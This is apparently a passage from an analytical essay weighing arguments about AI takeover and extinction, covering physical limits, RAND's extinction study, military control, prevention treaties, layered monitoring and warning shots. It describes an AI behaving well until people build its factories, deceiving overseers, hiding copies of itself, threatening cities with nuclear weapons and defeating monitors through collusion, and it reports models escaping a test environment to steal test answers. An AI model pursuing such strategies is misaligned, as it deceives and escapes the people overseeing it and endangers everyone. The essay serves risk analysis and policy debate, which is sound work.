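Testing matters more when a project needs several new parts to work together. With five new proteins and one attempt at each, all five would bind about once in 65,000 tries. If the designer can test 40 candidates for each part separately, or 200 in total, the chance of finding all five is about 95 percent. So an AI with this hit rate could design something fairly complicated after one round of tests, but almost never without any. Even then, a protein that binds to its target may do nothing useful there.

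The models did much better when they started from proteins that already worked. In a second set of experiments, they rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. They did the same for fragments of five antibodies that doctors use as treatments, and 179 of 272 new versions still bound. These rates of 70 and 66 percent support Soares's point that existing biology gives a designer a head start. That head start comes from experiments that evolution and earlier researchers had already done.

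Soares himself explains why being good at prediction does not automatically make a model good at design. A model trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme might devote most of its effort to atoms in the middle, when only the few at the binding site matter to the engineer. He concludes that a designer has to focus on the questions that decide whether the result works. The designer must therefore know which questions those are, and engineers often learn this from failed tests.

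### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some of the missing information exists only in people's habits. Smith's example on Noahpinion is Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. Smith says nobody knows how Zeiss makes them so smooth, including the people who work there. Many employees each use small tricks that they may not notice, so nobody could get the method by stealing a document or hiring a few engineers. Chinese companies have spent four decades building similar knowledge of how to refine rare earths, metals that are difficult to separate from one another.

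An AI that had read everything on the internet would still lack these tricks, but Smith thinks AI could collect them quickly. A company could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record what they do, and place sensors throughout its plants. AI would combine the recordings and propose many small changes to the process. Some would fail, and the company would adopt the others and try again. According to Smith, this depends less on raw intelligence than on processing huge amounts of data fast.

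If he is right, AI will considerably shorten the delay caused by tacit knowledge, perhaps from decades to years. But the method works only inside a factory whose owner installs the equipment and lets the AI experiment. An escaped AI would not have that access, but a trusted one might get it from thousands of companies that wanted to lower their costs.

An AI's aim also determines when it needs this knowledge. To take control, it could keep Zeiss's employees working under its orders. It would have to master their skills before killing them, but only if it wanted new chips afterward. Tacit knowledge is therefore a bigger obstacle to extinction than to takeover, at least for an AI that intends to survive.

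### Building and moving things

A project that consists partly of thinking and partly of physical work can speed up only so much when the thinking gets faster. If thinking takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a ten-year project is 90 percent thinking. With thinking 1,000 times as fast, it takes just over a year, and with infinitely fast thinking it still takes a year. If it is half thinking, it takes at least five years.

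George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma, also argues from experience that human speed is not usually what limits hardware production. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he says he once expected AI to improve itself explosively but changed his mind after trying to ship hardware. Suppliers send the wrong part, devices fail after 20 minutes, and chips warp in the oven that solders them. He considers these problems manageable, but a chip still takes three months to make, and a boat from China takes three weeks regardless of who plans the voyage.

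However, Hotz mentions that one can pay for air freight instead. A good planner can also order parts earlier, cause fewer failures and choose a design that needs no new chips. In the formula, intelligence can reduce the amount of physical work as well as speed up the thinking. The size of that reduction depends on the project, so nobody can give a general figure.

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about superhuman AI, AI makes research on better algorithms 100 times as fast, even counting the time needed to run experiments. The scenario also assumes that faster research eventually reaches the same limits as slower research. If human scientists would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs run out after 18 to 37 days.

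That reasoning is about software. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, separates obstacles to better AI, such as a shortage of computing power, from obstacles to automating the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. People who take both seriously expect gradual change over decades. *AI 2027* disputes the first kind because clever researchers use computers more efficiently, and Alexander notes that better algorithms account for about half of AI's scaling since 2020. If only the first kind is weak, AI could become vastly superhuman while factories and ports are still much as they are now.

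*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh 2026) argues that stories of extinction by AI treat the physical world like a computer that can be hacked. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, has always assumed that machines could surpass people. He complains that these stories spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. In his view, such stories assume that a superintelligence could copy global supply chains overnight, predict the unpredictable, and prepare a worldwide attack undetected. He argues that hauling enough material around the planet to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and that doing so in secret would require impossible logistics.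 He rejects the comparison with chess for the same reason.

Kaveh is right that supply chains deserve more attention, but "overnight" exaggerates the speed of this scenario. Its AIs surpass people at every task during 2027 and kill them in 2030, which leaves roughly three years for construction. Whether that is enough depends on how much industry the AI controls at the start and how fast it can expand. If AI-run industry starts at a thousandth of the required size, it has to double ten times, or once every 3.6 months. If it starts at an eighth, it has to double three times, or once a year. Even that would be extraordinary by past standards, since the world economy, growing at about 3 percent a year, takes more than 20 years to double. The harder case is much less believable, and an AI could avoid it only if people had already handed over a large part of their industry.

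Armed forces change slowly too. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) recalls that as a company commander in the US Army he was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. To capture such an arsenal through software, an AI would have to wait until the military had replaced much of it with equipment that does not exist yet.

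Steckler concludes that several unlikely things would have to happen together. These may be less independent than he suggests, because a country desperate enough to automate its weapons would probably automate its factories too. His examples are also weaker evidence about the other two routes he describes, in which an AI builds its own weapons or persuades commanders not to fight. Still, the examples show that an organization can own better technology for decades without adopting it.

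Recent experience is also mild evidence against sudden change. Smith thinks that machines smarter than people already exist, yet he observes that most people still commute, sit at a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. Productivity growth is decent but not exceptional. The evidence is only mild because the best models are very new and companies have barely begun to reorganize around them.

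### Ways around the limits

Defenders of the argument about vastly superhuman AI can accept these limits and still answer that a superior mind would find ways around them, most obviously through simulation. An AI could try out millions of designs on a computer and build only the best. This works well where people already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power, but a simulation cannot contain a fact that nobody has measured. In MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. According to 凤凰网, that result has not yet been confirmed in a laboratory.

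Over-engineering is another way to deal with ignorance. An engineer who is unsure how strong a bridge has to be can make it five times stronger than the calculations require. An AI could similarly use more material than it expects to need, prepare spare parts and choose methods that work under a wide range of conditions. Its plan would then depend less on precise knowledge but require more resources, which is a problem for a system that has few resources or is trying to hide.

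Faster laboratories would help wherever experiments can run in parallel, as in the protein tests. Automated equipment could work all night and start each test as soon as the last one ended. But some experiments depend on the results of others, and some processes, such as cell division, take time however fast the equipment is. A material that must last five years needs either five years of testing or a reliable way to simulate aging.

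Defenders say robots could do the physical labor. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. Language models today run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Smith adds that better batteries make robots more practical, and that a data center as big as a football field could control a robot as small as an ant. These are good reasons to expect that AI will know how to operate robots, but someone still has to manufacture them from metal, motors and chips, so the argument still depends on how fast industry can double.

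The strongest reply is that the AI can wait, which requires no new technology. It can behave well while people build data centers, robots and automated factories, and then use them. Building them still takes time, but that time passes before anyone knows there is a conflict. The risk to the plan is that developers may discover or change the AI's goals first.

### A barrier or a delay?

None of the four limits seems to make a takeover impossible. Chaos rules out some plans, such as those that depend on predicting the weather or a crowd's behavior months ahead, but an AI could choose one that it can adjust along the way. Collecting missing data, acquiring tacit knowledge and building things all take time, but an AI with enough access and resources could probably do all three eventually. These limits would therefore mainly delay a takeover, though a delay can determine whether it succeeds.

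Suppose that people have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a hostile AI and stopping it. A plan that takes three months then has an 86 percent chance of being completed, while a plan that takes three years has a 16 percent chance. If the monthly chance of discovery and stopping is only half a percent, the three-year plan has an 83 percent chance. A shortage of factories that stretches the plan from three months to three years could therefore save humanity or make little difference, depending on how closely people watch and whether they can use the extra time.

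The timing of the delay also matters. If the AI still needs years of experiments and construction before it can resist being switched off, its opponents have a chance to stop it. If it has secured control and is only waiting for robots to replace its human workers, the delay postpones extinction but doesn't undo the takeover. And if people trust the AI and are building the robots for it, each year of delay makes it stronger.

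So premise 1 holds when a vastly superhuman system first acts only if the system has a plan that requires very little building, or has waited until people have done most of the building for it.

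## Does it matter which weapons could kill everyone?

An AI that waited until people had built its robots and factories might be able to take control, but to cause extinction it would still need a way to kill everyone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked for such ways in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

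The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilization that left survivors did not count. They chose three threats that many people already consider existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each.

### Three routes to extinction

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all. Humans live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

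They were less sure about disease. A pandemic that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The team thought engineered pathogens could probably come close to that, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would need another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could not rule out this extinction risk or tell whether it was likely.

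Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". It adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. Someone would have to run a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors.

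The team expected to find no route to extinction, but they found one that is physically possible and another they could not rule out. Vermeer does stress how hard extinction would be, and people often cite the study as reassurance. But the team notes that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a small surviving population without working institutions would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Judging each method separately therefore makes extinction look somewhat harder than it is.

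### What an AI would need

The RAND team lists four things that an AI would need on any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer says the project would fail if any of the four were missing. But he thinks it's plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

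A vast capability lead would help an AI with some of these much more than others. Deception is a mental skill, so a vastly superhuman AI should be very good at it. The AI's objective depends on how developers train it, and its control of physical systems and independence from human maintainers depend mostly on how far people have automated their economies.

Extinction without a takeover is less likely because the AI would have to keep running after the people who maintain it died. If power stations stopped when their operators died, the AI would probably shut down before it could reach the last isolated communities. An AI that attacked before it could maintain itself might kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors for humanity to recover.

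The requirement that an AI deliberately aim for extinction does not hold in every case. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is believable for the three his team studied. But an AI indifferent to human survival might cause extinction as a side effect of covering the planet with its own factories, as in the ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

### Control before killing

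The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns about such dangers, replied to the study a month after it appeared. It objected that nothing would limit an advanced AI to nuclear weapons, disease and global heating. It also argued that the RAND team had tried to predict the choices of something much smarter than themselves, and that such predictions are unreliable.

Its main objection is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. People who seize power seldom do it by killing all their future subjects. They show enough strength to end resistance, and an AI could do the same, perhaps with the help of propaganda or hired humans. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. The difficulty of killing 8 billion people who are free to resist would then be a poor measure of the danger.

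The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The country had 9 million people, so by this count the attackers had to kill only about 0.01 percent of the population to take control.

That figure understates what the conquest required. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the five days of fighting, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. Still, even several times as many deaths would be a tiny share of the population. A bigger problem is that the country did not surrender completely. The government had escaped to London and continued the war from there, with its navy and colonies. An AI trying to rule the world would have to defeat or outlast everyone who refused to give in, though there would be nobody outside to rescue the losers.

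The Dutch also surrendered to an occupier that needed them. Germany wanted their farms, factories and officials, and most people could expect to live if they obeyed. People who believed that an AI would kill them anyway would gain nothing by surrendering, and might fight on after losses that would normally end a war. To get them to surrender, the AI would have to hide its intentions or make people doubt them.

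The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's argument. About 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands, and the occupiers murdered roughly three-quarters of them, using the country's population records to find them. Surrender did not protect people the new rulers meant to kill, and control of the state made the killing far easier. Many of the others survived in hiding, often with help from neighbors, until Germany lost the war. An AI with lasting control would not be defeated, so people hiding from it could not count on being liberated.

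But bombing does not always bring surrender. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed yet again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. The Observatory acknowledges that the Dutch may not have fought especially hard. The Dutch case shows that conquest can take little effort, but one case doesn't show how much it usually takes.

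The Observatory's claim that an AI would have no deadline after taking control depends on that control being extremely secure. Suppose the AI restricted births so that each generation was half as large as the one before. Humanity would shrink from 8 billion to fewer than 5,000 in 21 generations, or between five and six centuries. The AI would need none of the weapons that RAND examined, but it would have to stay in power all that time. If it had a one in a thousand chance of losing control each year, its chance of lasting 550 years would be 58 percent, falling to 0.4 percent if the yearly risk were one in a hundred.

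Taking control would also change the AI's reasons for killing. An AI at war with humanity might kill people to protect itself, but it would have less need to do so once they could no longer threaten it. It might still want their land and energy. Cold Takes uses "defeat" for an outcome in which people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and only the first of these is extinction. After a secure takeover, which of them happened would depend largely on the AI's goals and much less on how lethal any particular weapon was.

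### How an AI might gain an army

If control comes first, the most important question is whether an AI could defeat or neutralize the world's armed forces. Jake Steckler, a former US Army company commander, considers three ways it might try: seizing existing weapons, building its own, or getting military leaders not to fight back. He doubts that an AI could capture today's arsenal through software. He adds that the AI would have to want power, and that people would have to be careless enough to let it gain the means.

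Steckler takes recent incidents seriously, including AI agents that escaped from their test environments and hacked companies, but he doubts that such agents could beat an army. Most military equipment is physically guarded, run by people and disconnected from the internet. Even drones that manufacturers describe as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, and need people to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. He expects this to change slowly, since some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete.

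Steckler thinks no single obstacle is insurmountable, so his argument relies on their combined effect. That reasoning works well for any one of his three approaches, because each needs several things to go right. But an AI would need only one approach to succeed, so its overall chance is at least as high as its chance with the easiest approach.

An AI's easiest route might be to threaten people instead of fighting them. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons is little comfort here, because a threat does not have to involve extinction to be effective. An AI that controlled even a small part of the world's nuclear arsenal could threaten to destroy cities, and governments might well give in. The threat would be less believable if the AI still depended on human power stations and repair crews, because carrying it out might destroy the AI too. RAND's fourth requirement, the ability to run without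 people, therefore matters for blackmail as well as for killing.

The most direct published counterargument is Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), which appeared four months before Steckler's essay. Cotra argues that armed forces will come to depend on AI because they will need it to defend against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. This is already happening in computer security, where AI finds so many flaws in important software that developers rely on AI to fix them fast enough. She writes that every country's military would eventually be "wholly dependent" on AI for protection from other countries' AI-run militaries.

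An AI in that position would already control the arsenal, because people would have put it in charge. Cotra warns that misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments, despite having different goals.

Steckler's cavalry example fits both views. The US Army was slow to replace its horses in peacetime, but it fought most of the Second World War with trucks and tanks. An army may ignore a better technology for decades and then adopt it within a few years when an enemy forces it to. Steckler's evidence is therefore strongest for the next few years of peace, and Cotra's argument for a world in which rival powers already use advanced AI against each other.

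Cotra also describes a route that bypasses the armed forces, in which one company gets far ahead of the others. If AI sped up progress tenfold, a three-month lead would be equal to two and a half years of progress at the old speed. A company that kept its best systems to itself might use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. The military would not have to change how it buys equipment, but the company would still have to build the weapons without its government stopping it.

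Recent estimates suggest how big an obstacle that government would be. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of this, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government.

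These numbers are largely informed guesses, and they concern human power grabs rather than misaligned AI. But the same obstacle would matter to an AI. A system that had escaped onto the internet would have to get past governments, while one that a government trusted with its defenses would already have access to them. So the chance of a takeover depends heavily on how much authority governments give to AI, and people who study armies, procurement and politics know more about that than people who train models.

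### What a failed search is worth

A failed search for a way to kill everyone can be evidence that there is none, though the Observatory is right that it isn't proof. A vastly superhuman AI might think of something that never occurred to the RAND team.

Suppose that, before anyone has looked, a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a vastly superhuman AI would have a workable way to kill everyone. Call this possibility R, and let d be the chance that a human team would find a way if one existed. If the team never mistakes an unworkable plan for a workable one, then after an unsuccessful search

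P(R | nothing found) = P(R) × (1 − d) / [P(R) × (1 − d) + 1 − P(R)]

The answer depends greatly on how good the team is at searching.

| Chance that the team would find a way if one existed | Probability of R after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 80% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 90% | 29% |

If the team had a 30 percent chance of finding a workable way and found none, the forecaster should become slightly less worried. Had the team found one, the forecaster would have become certain of R. Anyone who would count finding a way as evidence for the danger has to count failing to find one as at least slight evidence against it.

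More searching has limited value, however, if some methods are beyond human imagination. Suppose that the 80 percent consists of a 40 percent chance that there is a method people could think of, and a 40 percent chance that the only workable methods are ones they could not. A perfect search that found nothing would rule out the first possibility, leaving

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 67 percent

Hiring more teams would not lower this figure, because they would all miss the same possibilities. History suggests they could miss a lot. If a panel of physicists had been asked in 1930 how a single bomb could destroy a city, they would probably have found no way, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission.

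The general requirements for extinction are more useful here than the details of known weapons. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to be inadequate. These conditions apply to any weapon, known or unknown. An AI with a new technology would still have to build enough of it and reach the last survivors. RAND's analysis of isolated communities therefore remains relevant even if its list of weapons does not.

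The heating scenario in the RAND study should make a forecaster more confident that some physically possible way to kill everyone exists, but the obstacles to all three methods should make them less confident that an AI could use one quickly or in secret. The Observatory goes too far in saying that the study's main conclusion adds nothing meaningful to the debate, but anyone who uses the study to dismiss the risk of extinction is also misreading it.

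### Speed, warning and motive

Knowing the likely methods also helps predict how much warning people would have. Producing enough gas to heat the planet would take a large industry, which inspectors might notice while there was still time to act. A pandemic could spread around the world much faster. An AI that planned to command robot armies would have to wait for governments to buy the robots, and much of that spending would be public.

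A gradual loss of control might give no such warning. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes later work by Alvin Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, and the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux. They modeled how AI could erode people's ability to set and pursue their own goals. Boudreaux says there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when people lose it. Decisions might just seem to get easier, until AI had shaped every option people were choosing from.

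*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that each stage of a catastrophe, whether sudden or gradual, needs its own evidence. For example, proof that an AI could cripple the world's banks would not show that people could never rebuild them, and proof that people had delegated many decisions to AI would not show that they could never take them back.

The methods available to an AI may also affect whether it attacks. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little to lose by trying, whereas one with only one or two difficult routes might do better by cooperating. Better protection for weapons or laboratories could therefore make an AI less likely to attack, even if its goals stayed the same.

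## Can human countermeasures still change the outcome?

People could resist a hostile AI by guarding weapons and laboratories, but they could also refuse to build it, catch it while it was still fairly weak, or try to bargain with it once they could no longer beat it. Premise 1 of the argument, that a system with a vast capability lead can overcome any human response, applies directly only to responses made after the lead has become vast. It is no reason to think that people will fail to prevent such a system, or that they would lose to one whose lead was still small.

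### Before anyone has a vast lead

The people most certain that humanity would lose to a superintelligence put most of their hope in preventing one from being built. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which, as Kraus describes it, governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. On their book's website they offer *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, while admitting that they are not experts in international law. They evidently think politics will decide whether humanity ever faces the opponent described in premise 1.

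Accepting the argument makes prevention more valuable. Suppose again that there is a 20 percent chance that someone builds a misaligned AI with a vast lead, and a 98 percent chance that it would then cause extinction, for a total risk of 19.6 percent. Doubling humanity's chance of surviving such an AI, from 2 to 4 percent, would lower the total risk to 19.2 percent, but halving the chance that anyone builds one would lower it to 9.8 percent. A ban that achieved this would reduce the risk only while it lasted, unless people used the time to learn how to align such systems.

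Steven Pinker, a psychologist who is skeptical of AI doom, has a similar remedy: "don't build one." Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote this advice in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and explain why it may be hard to follow. People would have to recognize a dangerous system before they finished building it, and everyone able to build one would have to cooperate. But new AI models have often had abilities their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. And when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

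Many people inside those companies have since moved closer to the idea. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on "Pacing the Frontier," a statement they signed in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, said they don't want a pause now but want the option of one later.

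AI companies want outside help because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each gains commercially by racing, whatever the others do. To escape, each company needs to know that its rivals have slowed down, so a way to check is as important as the promise to slow down. A great deal of money is also at stake, since expectations about AI support roughly 40 percent of the stock market, and American companies and officials worry that China would take the lead if they slowed down.

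*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible laws for the leading AI developers. These would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and societies choose to do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. On this view, estimating extinction risk partly means predicting those choices.

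### While the lead is small

Some skeptics expect several more chances to stop a dangerous AI after someone has built it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the *checkpoints for intervention* argument. The AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centers until they had fully automated the economy. It could not kill large numbers of people without weapons, which governments could refuse to give it. And if it became threatening, people could switch it off.

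Swoboda and colleagues find these later checkpoints unconvincing. They expect a superintelligence to make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and break into military networks. They also expect it to foresee attempts to switch it off, and think it might hide copies of itself or become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

This reply is reasonable for an AI far beyond human ability, but in that case it mostly restates premise 1. Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and after superintelligence, which leaves out an AI that is only slightly ahead of people. Such an AI would need the same electricity and chips, and it might well fail to deceive everyone who supplied them. Checkpoints are therefore most useful if people reach them early, and they lose much of their value if governments hand over weapons and factories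 before discovering the AI's goals.

Kraus finds many missed opportunities of this kind in the story of Sable, the AI that defeats humanity in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Sable might have struggled to hide its misalignment if the researchers had paid more attention when it began to think in a language they could not interpret. Tighter security might have stopped it from stealing a copy of itself from the company, and might have prevented the pandemic if biological laboratories had adopted it too. Sable is also lucky. Its developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulations, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus thinks all this would be especially implausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

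A real incident gives some support to both sides. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into another company's systems to steal the answers to a test. According to Nolan, the other company detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. So a leading AI developer failed to contain its systems and was slow to realize what they had done, but an outsider still noticed. However, these models were trying to get a better test score, and a system trying to stay free for years would have more reason to hide what it was doing.

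Soares expects people to waste the chances they get. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he imagines developers who find their AI planning to kill everyone. They retrain it until it no longer seems to be doing so, ignoring warnings that they may have removed only the visible signs. Carlsmith thinks the head of an AI company who saw such a plan would react much more strongly, but he is less confident that they would react that way to subtler signs of bad intentions.

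### How imperfect defenses combine

None of these measures has to be reliable by itself. If each one stops a hostile AI 40 percent of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that the AI gets past all n of them is 0.6ⁿ. It would get past four such measures 13 percent of the time and eight less than 2 percent of the time.

The weak point of this calculation is independence. An AI that finds one trick to fool every monitor, or one person with access to everything, can defeat all the defenses together. Let c be the chance that it has such a method. The chance that it gets through is then

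c + (1 − c) × 0.6ⁿ

which can never fall below c, however many measures people add.

| Number of measures | Gets through if c = 0 | Gets through if c = 30% | Gets through if c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 72% | 96% |
| 2 | 36% | 55% | 94% |
| 4 | 13% | 39% | 91% |
| 8 | 2% | 31% | 90% |

Going from one measure to eight lowers the AI's chance of success by 58 percentage points when c is zero, but by only 6 when c is 90 percent. These numbers are invented, but a larger capability lead presumably means a larger c, so the pattern is what we would expect if premise 1 is true. Adding defenses would therefore help people most while the lead was small.

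Whether AI monitors fail together depends partly on their goals. Kraus suggests using cheap, fast language models to review what more advanced systems write and remember. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay on the Windows on Theory blog, argues that this would work under "bounded misalignment," in which models misbehave in ways related to their assigned task. Current models do this when, for example, they follow the letter of an instruction and ignore its purpose. As long as misalignment stays bounded, a model and its monitor will not secretly cooperate toward some third goal, so more monitoring makes detection more likely. If all the monitors colluded, adding more would be useless.

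The essay's author thinks current models are not scheming in this way but cannot rule out that more capable ones will. Some people suspect that models already scheme and are too good at it for anyone to notice. The author therefore recommends monitoring a model throughout its training, to catch scheming before it is skilled enough to hide it.

Defenses that work in different ways should also be harder to defeat all at once. An AI that could fool every software monitor might still need a person to unlock a laboratory door.

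Repeated attempts are another problem. If eight independent measures together let a hostile AI through 1.7 percent of the time, 50 independent attempts give it a 57 percent chance of getting through at least once. Defenders therefore have to respond to failed attempts by shutting the system down or fixing the weakness it tried to exploit.

### Would people learn from a warning shot?

A failed attack might also persuade governments to stop anyone from building a stronger system. Soares doubts this. He describes COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics that did not even lead to a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, and he considers its benefits very dubious. AI, by contrast, has large and obvious benefits, and enormous businesses would resist any restrictions.

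Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction despite doing far less damage than COVID-19. He noted that people are often suspicious of new technology, which can help even when they overreact. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stopped it by turning off the entire internet. He could easily picture research bans afterward, and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing centers.

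Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but he did not expect one, because he thinks few AIs could do that much harm without also being able to kill everyone. So the two men disagree partly about AI capabilities. If w is the chance that a survivable disaster comes first, and r is the chance that people respond to it by stopping the dangerous research, warning shots prevent the worst outcome with probability w × r. If r is 60 percent, that probability is 24 percent for someone who puts w at 40 percent and 3 percent for someone who puts it at 5 percent.

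The nuclear precedent is also less encouraging than it looks. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power and Italy closed all its plants, but the Soviet authorities soon restarted the undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, and the last of them ran until 2000. Bans in some countries can greatly reduce the number of reactors, but similar bans on AI development would not prevent superintelligence if one country or company carried on.

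In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), published on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people can learn from a failure only if they understand what failed. After a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the cause in this way, so they retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

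Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a much less capable AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that governments sometimes react to a shock by doing something they already wanted to do. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were already prepared to push for one.

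According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an effective warning shot has to come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. People also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy has to be ready. A pandemic would be terrifying but hard to blame on AI. Nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, and it would be harder still to prove that an AI had helped to design a virus. Cyberattacks are easier to connect with AI, but the public might get used to them. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression abroad. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but caused panic buying, and people remember it much better.

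The post concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. Its checklist of conditions for such a warning shot is useful, but a disaster frightening enough to meet one condition would be more likely to meet several others. The post also acknowledges that effective regulation might come from many smaller events instead of one large one.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had responded to the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug," but events in 2026 appear to have prompted more action. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to control access to new models. Anthropic later had to suspend two models for several weeks. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused its training for a time,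 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." In September, lawmakers called on AI companies to negotiate a joint, externally verifiable framework for pacing development, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

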